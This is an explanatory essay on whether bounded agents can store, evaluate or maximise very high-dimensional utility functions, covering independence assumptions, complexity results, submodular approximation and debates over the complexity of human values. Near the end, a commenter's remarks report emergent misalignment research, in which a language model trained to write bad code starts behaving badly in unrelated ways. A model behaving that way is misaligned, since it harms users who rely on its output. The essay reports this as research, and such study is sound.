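# Whether a bounded agent can grasp a very high-dimensional utility function, and what follows for its behaviour

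## What it means for an agent to grasp a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use these functions to describe choice. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the act whose possible outcomes have the highest utility on average. Textbook examples have only a handful of outcomes, so the size of the function seldom comes up. But real outcomes differ in many respects, and a function sensitive to all of them may be too large for any finite agent to remember or calculate with. Whether this changes what the agent does is a question for decision theory and for agent foundations, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

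### Outcomes, features and expected utility

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, as far as the model in use describes them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella faces three outcomes: she stays dry but has the umbrella to carry, she stays dry with her hands free, or she gets wet. The same entry explains why "I have a bathing suit" is too incomplete to count as an outcome in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory. The suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so the outcome has to include the destination. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise assigns an agent's basic utilities to combinations of the things she ultimately cares about.

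A feature is one respect in which outcomes differ. Suppose a planner must settle n yes-or-no questions about a new town, such as whether it gets a park, a school or a night bus. Each full set of answers is a plan, or outcome, and her utility function assigns a number to each plan. With three features there are eight plans, so the whole function fits in a small table (the numbers are invented).

| Plan | Utility |
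|---|---|
| Park and school | 9 |
| Park, school and night bus | 7 |
| School and night bus | 6 |
| School | 5 |
| Park and night bus | 4 |
| Park | 3 |
| Night bus | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

In this table, the value of the night bus depends on what else is in the plan. It adds 1 to an empty plan but subtracts 2 from a plan that already has a park and a school, perhaps because all three together overstretch the town's budget.

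An agent who does not know which outcome will follow from an act needs expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an agent decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She gives "dry with umbrella" a utility of 5, "wet" 0 and "dry with free hands" 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. An agent who has to take risks therefore needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities as well as the order of her outcomes.

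### What the representation theorem shows

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences of a certain kind amount to maximising expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities and may have further lotteries as prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms for them. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or find them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A. Continuity requires that whenever B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and each is mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery, she finds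 the mixture with B at least as good as the mixture with A. For a finite set of outcomes, her preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a function from outcomes to numbers whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as she does. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The theorem does not require the agent to represent the function internally.

The same idea gives a way to measure utilities. We assign 0 to the planner's worst plan and 1 to her best, then offer her a choice between a middling plan and a lottery over those two. If she is indifferent when the chance of the best plan is 3/4, the middling plan has a utility of 3/4. Each plan needs its own comparison, so the method is easy to use with eight plans but infeasible with forty features, which produce more than a trillion plans.

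The independence axiom concerns the mixing of lotteries and doesn't restrict how features combine within an outcome. A planner who ranks lotteries by their expected value, using the table above, satisfies all four axioms even though the value of her night bus depends on the rest of the plan. She would also satisfy them with any other eight numbers in the table. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how many features a utility function can depend on or how complex their interactions can be.

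Completeness is more doubtful when outcomes are complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

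Several philosophers, among them Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have objected that an agent whose choices fit a utility function need not possess that function. The same choices also fit other descriptions, including some on which she does not maximise expected utility at all. Many decision theorists accept this point and regard it as harmless. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of a decision procedure, not as the procedure itself, so that rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise.

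### Dimension and bounded agents

The dimension of a utility function is the number of features it depends on. The planner's table has dimension three. If her numbers were the same with or without a night bus, the dimension would be two, even though plans would still differ in whether they included one. The dimension is defined relative to a fixed list of features, since we could also treat the eight plans as eight values of a single feature called "plan", which would make the dimension one. This would save no memory, because the table would still contain eight numbers.

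A bounded agent has finite memory, computing time and information. In *Bounded Rationality* (1997), the computer scientist Jon Doyle writes that ideal rationality requires a complete and consistent preference order, and a probability measure, over all possible contingencies. These may contain so much information that no computer could feasibly represent them, even with efficient formats such as Bayesian networks, which save space by recording only the direct dependencies between variables.

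Faster computers would not remove every such limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that such an agent must be smaller than its environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The survey makes this point about models, not utilities, but the same argument applies to a utility function whose features are as fine-grained as the world itself, unless some short rule generates all the numbers.

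### Storing, evaluating and maximising

"Grasping" a utility function can mean storing it, evaluating it at a given outcome, or finding its maximum. An agent stores the function if it holds a table or rule that assigns a number to every outcome. It can evaluate the function if it can work out the number for a given outcome in the time it has. It can maximise the function if it can find an outcome or act that no available alternative beats.

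An agent can store a utility function without being able to evaluate it. Suppose the planner judges a town solely by the length of the shortest bus round that stops at every amenity, with shorter being better. This rule fits on a postcard and covers plans of any size. But to score a single plan, she must solve the travelling salesman problem, and no known method is both exact and fast when there are many stops. A more extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is exactly defined, but *Embedded Agency* notes that it is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out the calculation, however long it runs.

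Designers of artificial agents often assume that an agent can evaluate outcomes. The essay *AGI will have learnt utility functions* uses "utility oracle" to mean a built-in function that returns a consistent value for any state of the world. It argues that such a function is extremely hard or impossible to build for complex goals in complex environments. The difficulty is writing the function down in advance. An agent that learned to score outcomes from experience might avoid this difficulty, but its scores would be estimates.

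Being able to evaluate a utility function does not guarantee being able to maximise it, as Camara (2020) proves in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*. The paper considers an insurance company that must accept or reject a contract from each of n clients. Each contract's payoff depends on an unknown state of the world, such as the severity of the coming summer's wildfires. The company's utility is log(c + net receipts), where c is a constant. The formula fits on one line, and anyone with a list of states and their probabilities can compute the expected utility of any given set of contracts. If the company knew the state, maximising would also be easy, since it would accept every contract that makes money in that state. Under uncertainty the contracts interact, because how dangerous it is to hold a contract that loses money in a bad summer depends on what else the company holds.

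Camara shows that choosing the best set is then NP-hard. A method that always did so efficiently, in time growing only polynomially with n, would also yield efficient methods for a large family of problems for which computer scientists have found none in more than half a century. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A greedy algorithm, which makes whatever choice looks best at each step, achieves at least half of the best attainable expected utility. The hardness result concerns the worst case as n grows. With twenty contracts there are about a million combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all.

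An agent can have one of the three abilities without having the one before it. For example, a planner who knows only that every amenity improves every plan can name the best plan, which is the one with every amenity, without being able to give a utility for any plan. She may need to know much less than the whole function to choose well.

### Two things a utility maximiser might constrain

People who call utility maximisers powerful and people who call the concept empty often mean different things when they talk about what maximisation constrains.

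In one sense, an agent grasps a utility function to the extent that it steers the world into a small set of outcomes it prefers. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes to quantify this using the agent's preference ordering and a measure of the space of outcomes, by counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds a default distribution, the probabilities of outcomes if the agent did nothing or took some default action. Optimisation power then depends on how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be by default. Suppose a lottery with equal chances would otherwise pick one of the eight town plans, and the planner gets the park, school and night bus built. Two of the eight are at least as good as hers, so the lottery would have done as well one time in four, which is two bits on the logarithmic scale usual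 for this measure.

The other meaning concerns what an observer knows. The claim that an agent maximises utility is predictive to the extent that it rules out things the agent might have done. An observer who has the planner's table, and knows she is free to choose any plan, can rule out seven of the eight plans. An observer who knows only that she maximises some utility function over complete plans cannot rule out any, because for each plan there is a possible table with that plan at the top.

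An agent's control over the outcome can be large while an observer's ability to predict her choice is small, or the reverse. A planner with forty features who finds the single best plan has picked one out of about a trillion, and an observer who knew only that she had some utility function could not have ruled out any of the others beforehand. If a ministry instead adopts her proposal one time in a hundred and otherwise draws a plan by lot, the resulting town depends almost entirely on luck. An observer with the table still knows exactly what she will propose, a park and a school, because even a small chance of adoption makes that the best proposal.

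### From size to weakness

A simple argument is that a utility function over very many features is too large for a bounded agent to grasp, so the agent can only approximate it, and the function therefore constrains outcomes only weakly. Each step of this argument is open to question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives some support to the claim that the function is too large to grasp. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would need a lot of memory, and also a lot of processing power if they are to affect its decisions. He offers this as a minor qualification to the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and it matters less as the agent's capacity grows. Much also depends on whether the function can be stated briefly. A table listing a utility for every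 combination of forty features is enormous, but the rule "one point for each amenity" covers any number of features in a few words. An agent may also grasp a function in one sense but not in another, as with the insurance company's function.

A bounded agent may not have to approximate its utility function. If acting as if it maximised expected utility is enough, it might choose well without representing the function at all. Bostrom does describe one reason to approximate. If part of the function takes a lot of memory or computation relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to discard that part. This reason is weakest for the parts that matter often. Agents also have alternatives to approximation. Doyle recalls Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which a decision maker looks only for an option that clears some threshold of utility, and Savage's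 advice to frame decisions in "small worlds" that leave out most of the detail.

The inference from approximation to weak constraint may be the least secure of all. Assessing it requires a definite meaning for "constrains", because an agent that steers loosely is different from one whose behaviour is hard to predict. Even in the steering sense, an approximate function can have a sharp maximum. Suppose the planner scores each amenity separately, 3 for the park, 5 for the school and 1 for the night bus, and adds up the scores. She will build all three, the one plan in eight that ranks first under her simplified function. That plan is second-best by the full table, so she has steered just as narrowly as before and missed the best plan by one place. This is a small error with three features. Whether it stays small with thousands depends on which features the simplification leaves out and how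 they interact with the rest.

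## How large a utility function gets as features are added

The planner's simplified score missed the best plan because her amenities interact. Writing her table as a sum shows where. Let p, s and b equal 1 if the town gets the park, the school and the night bus, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

U = 3p + 5s + b + ps − 3psb.

The first three terms are the separate scores she gave the amenities. The term ps adds a point when the town has both a park and a school, and −3psb subtracts three points when it has all three amenities. She dropped these last two terms from her simplified score.

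Every utility function on n yes-or-no features has exactly one expansion of this kind, with a coefficient for each group of features, including the empty group. Since n features form 2^n groups, the expansion is no shorter than the table unless many coefficients are zero.

### Counting the numbers

Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of outcomes, so a utility function over n features with no known structure needs 2^n numbers, one for each outcome. An additive function, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, needs n + 1 numbers, one for each feature and a constant. If features also interact in pairs, but not in larger groups, the function needs another n(n − 1)/2 numbers, one for each pair.

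| Structure | Numbers needed | n = 3 | n = 20 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2^n | 8 | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10^90 |
| Pairs interact | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 7 | 211 | 45,151 |
| Additive | n + 1 | 4 | 21 | 301 |

A computer can easily store a million numbers, but no person could answer the million questions about lotteries needed to measure them. The general figure for 300 features exceeds the estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Bacchus and Grove (1995) observe in *Graphical models for preference and utility* that critics of probability theory had long complained of "too many numbers", and that the complaint applies equally to utility. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, which saves two numbers in each case. An agent may care about only a few features, but Bacchus and Grove warn against relying on this.

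### What independence assumptions save and what they forbid

Decision theorists reduce these counts by assuming that an agent's preferences about some features do not depend on other features, but each assumption rules out certain preferences.

The strongest common assumption is additive independence. If the features are divided into non-overlapping groups, the groups are additively independent when the agent's ranking of lotteries depends only on the probabilities within each group, not on how the groups are correlated. As Bacchus and Grove explain, this holds exactly when utility is a sum of functions, one for each group. If each of the planner's three features forms its own group, the assumption reduces her eight numbers to four.

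Suppose the planner is offered two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of a town with both a park and a school or a town with neither. The second gives an even chance of a town with only a park or a town with only a school. Each lottery gives a 1/2 chance of a park and a 1/2 chance of a school, so a planner with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. But the first is worth 4.5 and the second 4 in this planner's table, so an additive function can't represent her preference for getting the park and the school together.

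Utility independence is weaker. A group of features is utility independent of the rest if the agent ranks lotteries over that group in the same way whatever fixed values the other features take. The utility function then has the form

U = f(rest) + g(rest) × h(group), with g always positive.

The other features can shift or rescale the utility of the group, but they cannot reverse the agent's preferences within it. In an example from Bacchus and Grove, an agent assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. Health is always better than illness and wealth is always better than poverty, so each is utility independent of the other. They are not additively independent, because the agent prefers an even chance of both or neither (worth 2.5) to an equal chance of each of the four combinations (worth 2). In the planner's table, the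 park and the school are each utility independent of the other features, but the night bus is not, because adding it improves an empty plan and makes a full one worse.

This weaker assumption may not reduce the number of constants needed. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, note that if each feature on its own is utility independent of the rest, the function can still require on the order of 2^n constants. With yes-or-no features, the assumption requires only that each feature always improves an outcome or always worsens it, which leaves all 2^n numbers free to vary within those limits. Reducing the count to n + 1 constants requires every group of features to be utility independent of the rest, and the function must then be essentially a sum or a product of one-feature functions.

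Bacchus and Grove introduce generalised additive independence, which allows the groups to overlap. It holds when the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to each combination of feature values within every group. This is equivalent to utility being a sum of functions, one for each group. In pairwise interaction, the groups are all the pairs of features.

If the planner's utility function allowed only pairwise interactions, it would need one fewer number. The utility of the full plan would follow from the other seven entries in her table as 9 + 4 + 6 − 3 − 5 − 1 + 0 = 10, but she actually gives it 7. This restriction rules out a preference between two lotteries. The first gives equal chances of the three one-amenity plans and the full plan. The second gives equal chances of the empty plan and the three two-amenity plans. For any two amenities, both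 lotteries give a 1/4 chance each of having both, neither, only the first, or only the second, so a planner with only pairwise interactions must be indifferent between them. By her table, the first lottery is worth 4 and the second 4.75, because she dislikes the combination of all three amenities, which pairwise terms cannot express.

Bacchus and Grove draw this structure as a graph. A line joins two features if the agent cares about the correlation between them even when all the other features are fixed. The utility function is then a sum with one term for each cluster of features that are all joined to one another, counting only clusters that no other feature could be added to. If 300 yes-or-no features form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, the function needs just 600 numbers. The graph does not show every way to simplify the function, because three features that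 interact only in pairs produce the same triangle as three features with a three-way interaction.

Additivity reduces computation as well as storage. An agent can compute the expected utility of an additive function over twenty features from the probability of each feature, without the probabilities of the million combinations. Additivity also makes plans easier to compare. Ha and Haddawy prove that when utility is additive, a plan that does at least as well as another on each feature separately is at least as good overall, whatever the weights.

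When utility is the product of feature scores, a plan with a higher average score on every feature can still have a lower expected utility. In one example, the first plan averages 1/2 on each of two features and the second averages 5/12 on each. But the first plan always scores zero on one feature or the other, so its expected utility is 0, while the second plan's is 1/18. An agent that wrongly assumes utility is additive can therefore choose the worse plan.

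### Features that vary continuously

Features such as travel time or air quality have a continuous range of values, so no finite table can list every outcome. Rounding the values solves this if small changes in the features make only small changes in utility. Suppose there are d features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing each by at most δ never changes utility by more than Lδ. The constant L bounds the function's slope.

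The agent can know the utility of every outcome to within e by dividing each scale into steps of length e/L. This cuts the space of outcomes into about (L/e)^d cells, and one number per cell is enough because utility varies by at most e within a cell. With L = 1 and e = 0.1, three features need a thousand cells and twenty features need 10^20. With twenty features, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by about a million.

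If the agent knew only the bound on the slope, a cleverer method of storage would not help much. The function could have a peak or a dip of e/2 in the middle of any cell without breaking the bound, and the agent could not infer which it has in one cell from the others. A function with a peak and one with a dip differ by e at the middle of the cell, so an agent that wants an error smaller than e/2 must store at least one bit for every cell.

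Additivity again greatly reduces how much the agent must store. The agent can store a separate one-dimensional function for each feature, using L/e steps for each, and the errors still add up to no more than e. For twenty features, with the same slope and accuracy as before, it needs about 200 numbers.

### Why most functions do not fit in memory

A counting argument shows that the difficulty arises with any encoding, not only with tables. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2^B functions. Even if a utility function only gives each outcome 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, n yes-or-no features produce 2^n outcomes and therefore 2^(2^n) possible functions. The agent can store at most a fraction 2^B / 2^(2^n) of them.

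With three features there are 256 such functions, and telling them apart takes eight bits. With forty features it takes about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. An agent with a trillion bits has only slightly less than that, but it can store at most one in every 2^(99 billion) of the functions. With 300 features, telling them all apart takes 2 × 10^90 bits.

Tolerating mistakes does not help much. If the agent accepts misjudging up to a tenth of all outcomes, one stored function can represent every function that differs from it on that many outcomes or fewer. When the number of outcomes is large, the agent still needs about 53 per cent of the original number of bits to cover every possible function.

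All this applies to almost every function in the mathematical sense, as if someone had chosen an agent's utilities by tossing a coin for each outcome. It does not show that any particular agent's utility function is too large to store.

### Dimension and description length

The rule "count the yes answers", like the earlier rule of one point for each amenity, is a utility function that works for any number of features. Its description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. With 300 features the function has dimension 300, but its description length hardly grows as features are added.

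This function is additive, but a function can have a short description without having any of the independence structures described above. Take the rule "1 if the number of yes answers is odd, 0 if it is even". Changing any one feature changes the utility, and whether it rises or falls depends on all the other features. If we expand the rule as a sum, every group of features except the empty one has a non-zero coefficient. This one-line rule is therefore among the most complex functions possible if we measure complexity by counting interactions.

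An agent can therefore store a high-dimensional utility function if the function has some regularity that lets a short program compute it. Without any such regularity, the function becomes too large to store as features are added. Independence between features is only one regularity that would suffice. Whether human values are regular enough is a separate, largely empirical question. An agent also cannot always tell whether a short rule could generate a large table, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every table.

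### Functions that are easy to store and hard to maximise

Camara's insurance company had a simple utility function that was hard to maximise because the company did not know the state of the world. Pairwise interactions between features can also make a utility function hard to maximise, even when there is no uncertainty.

Suppose the planner must place each of n venues either north or south of a river. Some pairs make bad neighbours, such as a concert hall and a library, and her utility is the number of these pairs on opposite sides. Each venue has one feature, which is 1 if the venue is in the north and 0 if it is in the south. If x and y are the features of two clashing venues, the pair contributes x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the venues are on opposite sides and 0 otherwise. For 300 venues, the whole function has at most 45,151 coefficients, and anyone can score a plan by counting the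 clashing pairs it separates.

Finding the best plan is the maximum cut problem, which is to split the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Like the insurance company's problem, it is NP-hard. Three venues that all clash with one another create a conflict, since at most two of the three pairs can be separated. With hundreds of venues, how the planner settles one conflict affects many others. She can still guarantee a fairly good plan by placing the venues one at a time, each on whichever side separates it from more of the already placed venues it clashes with. This separates at least half of the clashing pairs.

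Whether features enhance or reduce one another's value matters as much as how many interactions there are. A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more to a large collection than to a smaller one contained in it. Goemans, Harvey and colleagues note in *Approximating Submodular Functions Everywhere* that submodular functions can be minimised efficiently, but that maximising them is NP-hard because maximum cut is a special case. Maximising a function with increasing returns is equivalent to minimising its negative, which is submodular. A planner whose amenities only enhance one another can therefore find her best plan efficiently, even if every pair interacts.

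Goemans and colleagues also note that asking for the values of about n² cuts is enough to reconstruct a network exactly. The planner's adviser could therefore learn her whole function from a manageable number of questions, store it and use it to score any plan, but still have no efficient way to find the best one.

The same difficulty appears in the theory of consumer choice. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, consider a shopper who wants electronic products that together provide several functions, such as phone calls, email and music. Each product has a price and provides some of the functions. Her utility is 1 if her purchases cover every function and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether she can reach a utility of 1 within her income is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is easy to check.

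The same result holds for utility functions that satisfy the usual assumptions of economics, provided that goods come in whole units and an arithmetic formula gives the utility. In the proof, every good costs 1. The formula counts the goods the shopper has bought that provide each function she wants, then multiplies these counts together, so the utility is zero if any function is missing. Reaching a utility of 1 with an income of t therefore means finding t goods that together provide every function, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

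The result depends on whether the shopper has her utility function as a list or as a formula. With a list of the utility of every affordable bundle, she could find the best one in time proportional to the list's length, but that length grows exponentially with the number of products. Gilboa and colleagues consider a formula more realistic, since people do not picture every bundle they could afford. They give the example of John, who spends a little over $3 a day on a coffee and a newspaper and believes he cannot afford $99 a month for a car. He knows both prices but has never considered giving up the coffee and newspaper to pay for the car. When a friend points out that he could, he buys the car.

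One objection is that a consumer has to maximise only her own utility function, which might be easy. Gilboa and colleagues accept that some functions are trivial to maximise, such as one that depends only on the quantity of a single good. They reply that new products keep appearing, so the consumer repeatedly faces a new function. This makes a general method more useful to her, but it does not show that the functions she faces are hard to maximise.

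*Complexity and economics* (2011) objects that economic theory assumes only that a consumer's behaviour fits the maximisation of some utility function. It shows that if her behaviour fits any such function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise for every budget. A companion paper, *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, concludes that making rational choices can be easier than solving the optimisation problem that defines them. These results counter the claim that consumer theory requires people to do impossible calculations, but they do not help an agent whose utility function is already settled, because the easy function that fits its behaviour may not be the one it wants to maximise.

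### How well a smaller function can stand in

An agent that cannot store its utility function exactly might store a smaller one that is never far wrong. Computer scientists have studied this closely for submodular functions, which are often used to model how much a buyer values a bundle of goods. An estimate is within a factor α if the true value of every bundle lies between the estimate and α times the estimate.

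Goemans and colleagues suppose that an algorithm can query the value of any bundle, but that the number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of items, n. For matroid rank functions, a class of submodular functions in which each item adds either 1 or nothing to a bundle's value, their algorithm estimates every bundle's value to within a factor of √(n + 1). It assigns one number to each item and estimates a bundle's value as the square root of the sum of its items' numbers. For all submodular functions in which extra items never reduce a bundle's value, the factor is of order √n log n.

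These guarantees are loose. With 300 items, √(n + 1) is about 17, so a bundle estimated at 1 could be worth as much as 17. Better questions would not improve the factor much, because *Submodular approximation* (2008) proves that no algorithm limited to polynomially many questions can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than √(n/ln n).

*Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions* (Cohavi and Dobzinski, 2014) gives a method for building a sketch, a short approximate description of a function, that is accurate to within a factor of about √n and takes roughly n^(3/2) questions, ignoring logarithmic terms. The method is easiest to follow for matroid rank functions. For bundles worth no more than √n, the sketch only needs to record which single items have any value, because an estimate of 1 is close enough. For bundles of a higher value k, it stores as many non-overlapping bundles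 as possible that contain k/2 items and are worth k/2, of which there can be at most 2√n. It then estimates the value of any other bundle from its largest overlap with a stored one.

Limits on the number of questions an agent can ask restrict what it can learn, but an agent might know its own utility function without asking. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, prove that storage is limited too. For some matroid rank functions, no description of polynomial length gives every value to within a factor that grows more slowly than about n^(1/3). They construct a family of bundles, more numerous than any polynomial in n, in which each bundle can have either a low value or one about n^(1/3) times higher, regardless of the values of the others. The counting argument therefore applies even to functions with diminishing returns, and even when the agent accepts large errors.

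The limits are less severe for functions that are nearly additive. Curvature measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of its stand-alone value an item can lose when the agent already has everything else. An additive function has a curvature of 0. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) gives a lower bound on the error factor for learning from examples that depends on the curvature κ. Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the bound is

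n^(1/3) / (1 + (n^(1/3) − 1)(1 − κ)).

With a thousand items, it falls from 10 when κ = 1 to about 1.8 when κ = 1/2, and to 1 when the function is additive.

Much smaller descriptions are possible if the agent needs to be accurate only on average. *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2013) covers submodular functions with values between 0 and 1. When every outcome is equally likely, such a function can be approximated with a typical error of ε using only (1/ε²) log(1/ε) features, up to a constant factor. This number is the same whether the original function has three hundred features or three million. For XOS functions, a broader class of valuations, the number is at most exponential in 1/ε² and also does not depend on n.

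This is partly because typical outcomes tend to have similar utilities. Balcan and Harvey show that for a matroid rank function, almost all bundles of the same size have nearly the same value. For a simpler example, take an additive utility function equal to the fraction of 300 features that are present. If every outcome is equally likely, utility has an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. An agent that stored only the number 1/2 would be nearly right about almost every outcome, but it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, even though the best has a utility of 1 and the worst 0.

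## Whether human values reduce to a few dimensions

Human values are the standard example of a utility function too large for an agent to grasp. People care about many features of the world, but a short rule might cover them all. The dispute is over whether such a rule exists and how many separate quantities drive human choices.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no short program describes what people value. If programmers had to finish an AI's utility function in advance, with no further information from people, he thinks the function would have to contain a large amount of data to produce acceptable outcomes. A short program might still be enough to make an AI learn that data from people.

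Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Some of these look like means to others. Freedom, for example, often makes people happier. But an agent that cared only about happiness would look for the most effective way to produce it, and might fill the world with brains fixed at maximum happiness. Anyone who objects that these brains lack freedom wants freedom for its own sake, not only for the happiness it brings.

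Yudkowsky argues that no simple principle generates the whole list, because fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. Like the earlier count of utility functions that fit in memory, this figure applies to random choices. Human values come from evolution and experience, so it is only weak evidence about them.

Yudkowsky also claims that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in the description of human values can lose most of the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve nothing worthwhile if the missing 50 bytes required someone to be conscious of the life it created. Fragility is a separate claim from complexity, because a long description could tolerate many small errors.

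The thesis also depends on how much computation is available, because a bounded agent needs a description of human values that it can use. Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny program might pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. He sets this aside because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard whole populations of thinking beings.

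### The bottleneck argument

The post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human motivation passes through a small number of channels, each carrying little information. Evolution works through small genetic changes, which can adjust behaviour locally if there are only a few channels to adjust. A person's choices would then depend on a few signals computed from many more features. An observer would only have to learn how the person responds to those signals. According to the post, this is the only reason anyone could hope to align an AI with human values.

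The post takes the inconsistency of human values as a sign of lossy compression, whereas many writers treat it as an obstacle to learning those values. But compression alone doesn't make preferences inconsistent. The town planner's simplified score ignored how her amenities interact, yet it ranked all eight plans consistently. An agent that always maximises the same function of three signals will be indifferent between outcomes that produce the same signals, but its preferences will be consistent. Inconsistency requires another cause, such as inattention, noise, or weights that shift with circumstances.

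### How many demonstrations would be enough

To show what a bottleneck would save, the post uses a formula from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). In the paper, an apprentice watches an expert perform a task, such as driving, without knowing what reward the expert is pursuing. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and a γ of 0.99 to about a hundred.

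The expert's expected total reward depends only on the weights and on the expected discounted total of each feature. An apprentice that closely matches those feature totals will therefore do about as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that, to come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to watch m demonstrations, where

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

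The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Discount factor | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

In each row, the number of demonstrations is about 177 times as large for a thousand features as for ten. The theorem gives a number of samples that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it doesn't support the post's conclusion that complex values would be hopeless to learn because an observer would need at least 20 billion. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an apprentice on a simulated grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99 approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the formula gives about a billion with the post's settings.

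The 177-fold gap also depends on the method of proof. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a similar guarantee in which the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With γ = 0.99, the post's other settings and no further sources of error, their formula gives 108 million demonstrations for ten features and 191 million for a thousand. The increase is small because the weights add up to 1, so the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in a single feature. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

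The post's choice of ε also inflates the numbers. It describes 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance, but in the theorem ε is an absolute amount of reward. Total reward can reach 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.1 is 1 per cent of the maximum in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second. If we allow an error of 10 per cent of the maximum, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand, with either discount factor.

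None of this shows that complex values are easy to learn. The theorem assumes the apprentice already knows the right features, and finding them may be the hardest part of learning human values. It also guarantees only that the apprentice performs about as well as the expert in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward function, which an agent would need to judge outcomes the expert never faced.

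### What counts as low-dimensional

One commenter under the post supported this idea with research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model that learns to do one bad thing, such as write bad code, starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this change. The commenter inferred that a very small part of the model's activity underlies its understanding of morality.

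Another commenter replied that such a direction tracks the model's estimate of how good something is, but does not describe goodness. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

The first commenter accepted this and suggested looking for the description in the model's weights. Some models with a decent grasp of goodness fit in about 8 gigabytes, including everything else stored in them, so 8 gigabytes is a rough upper limit on the length of an approximate description. That limit is eight million times the 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's illustration, so it is compatible with his thesis.

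A further objection is that a simple reward system can produce complex values. A person's values also depend on experience, which contains an enormous amount of information, so their description can be longer than the reward system's. The commenter who raised this also doubted that the genetic bottleneck explains much, since any effective learner has to favour simple solutions. The post's author describes the argument as a claim only about the architecture of evolved agents. That claim could be true even if the learned values had a very long description.

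### The proposed test

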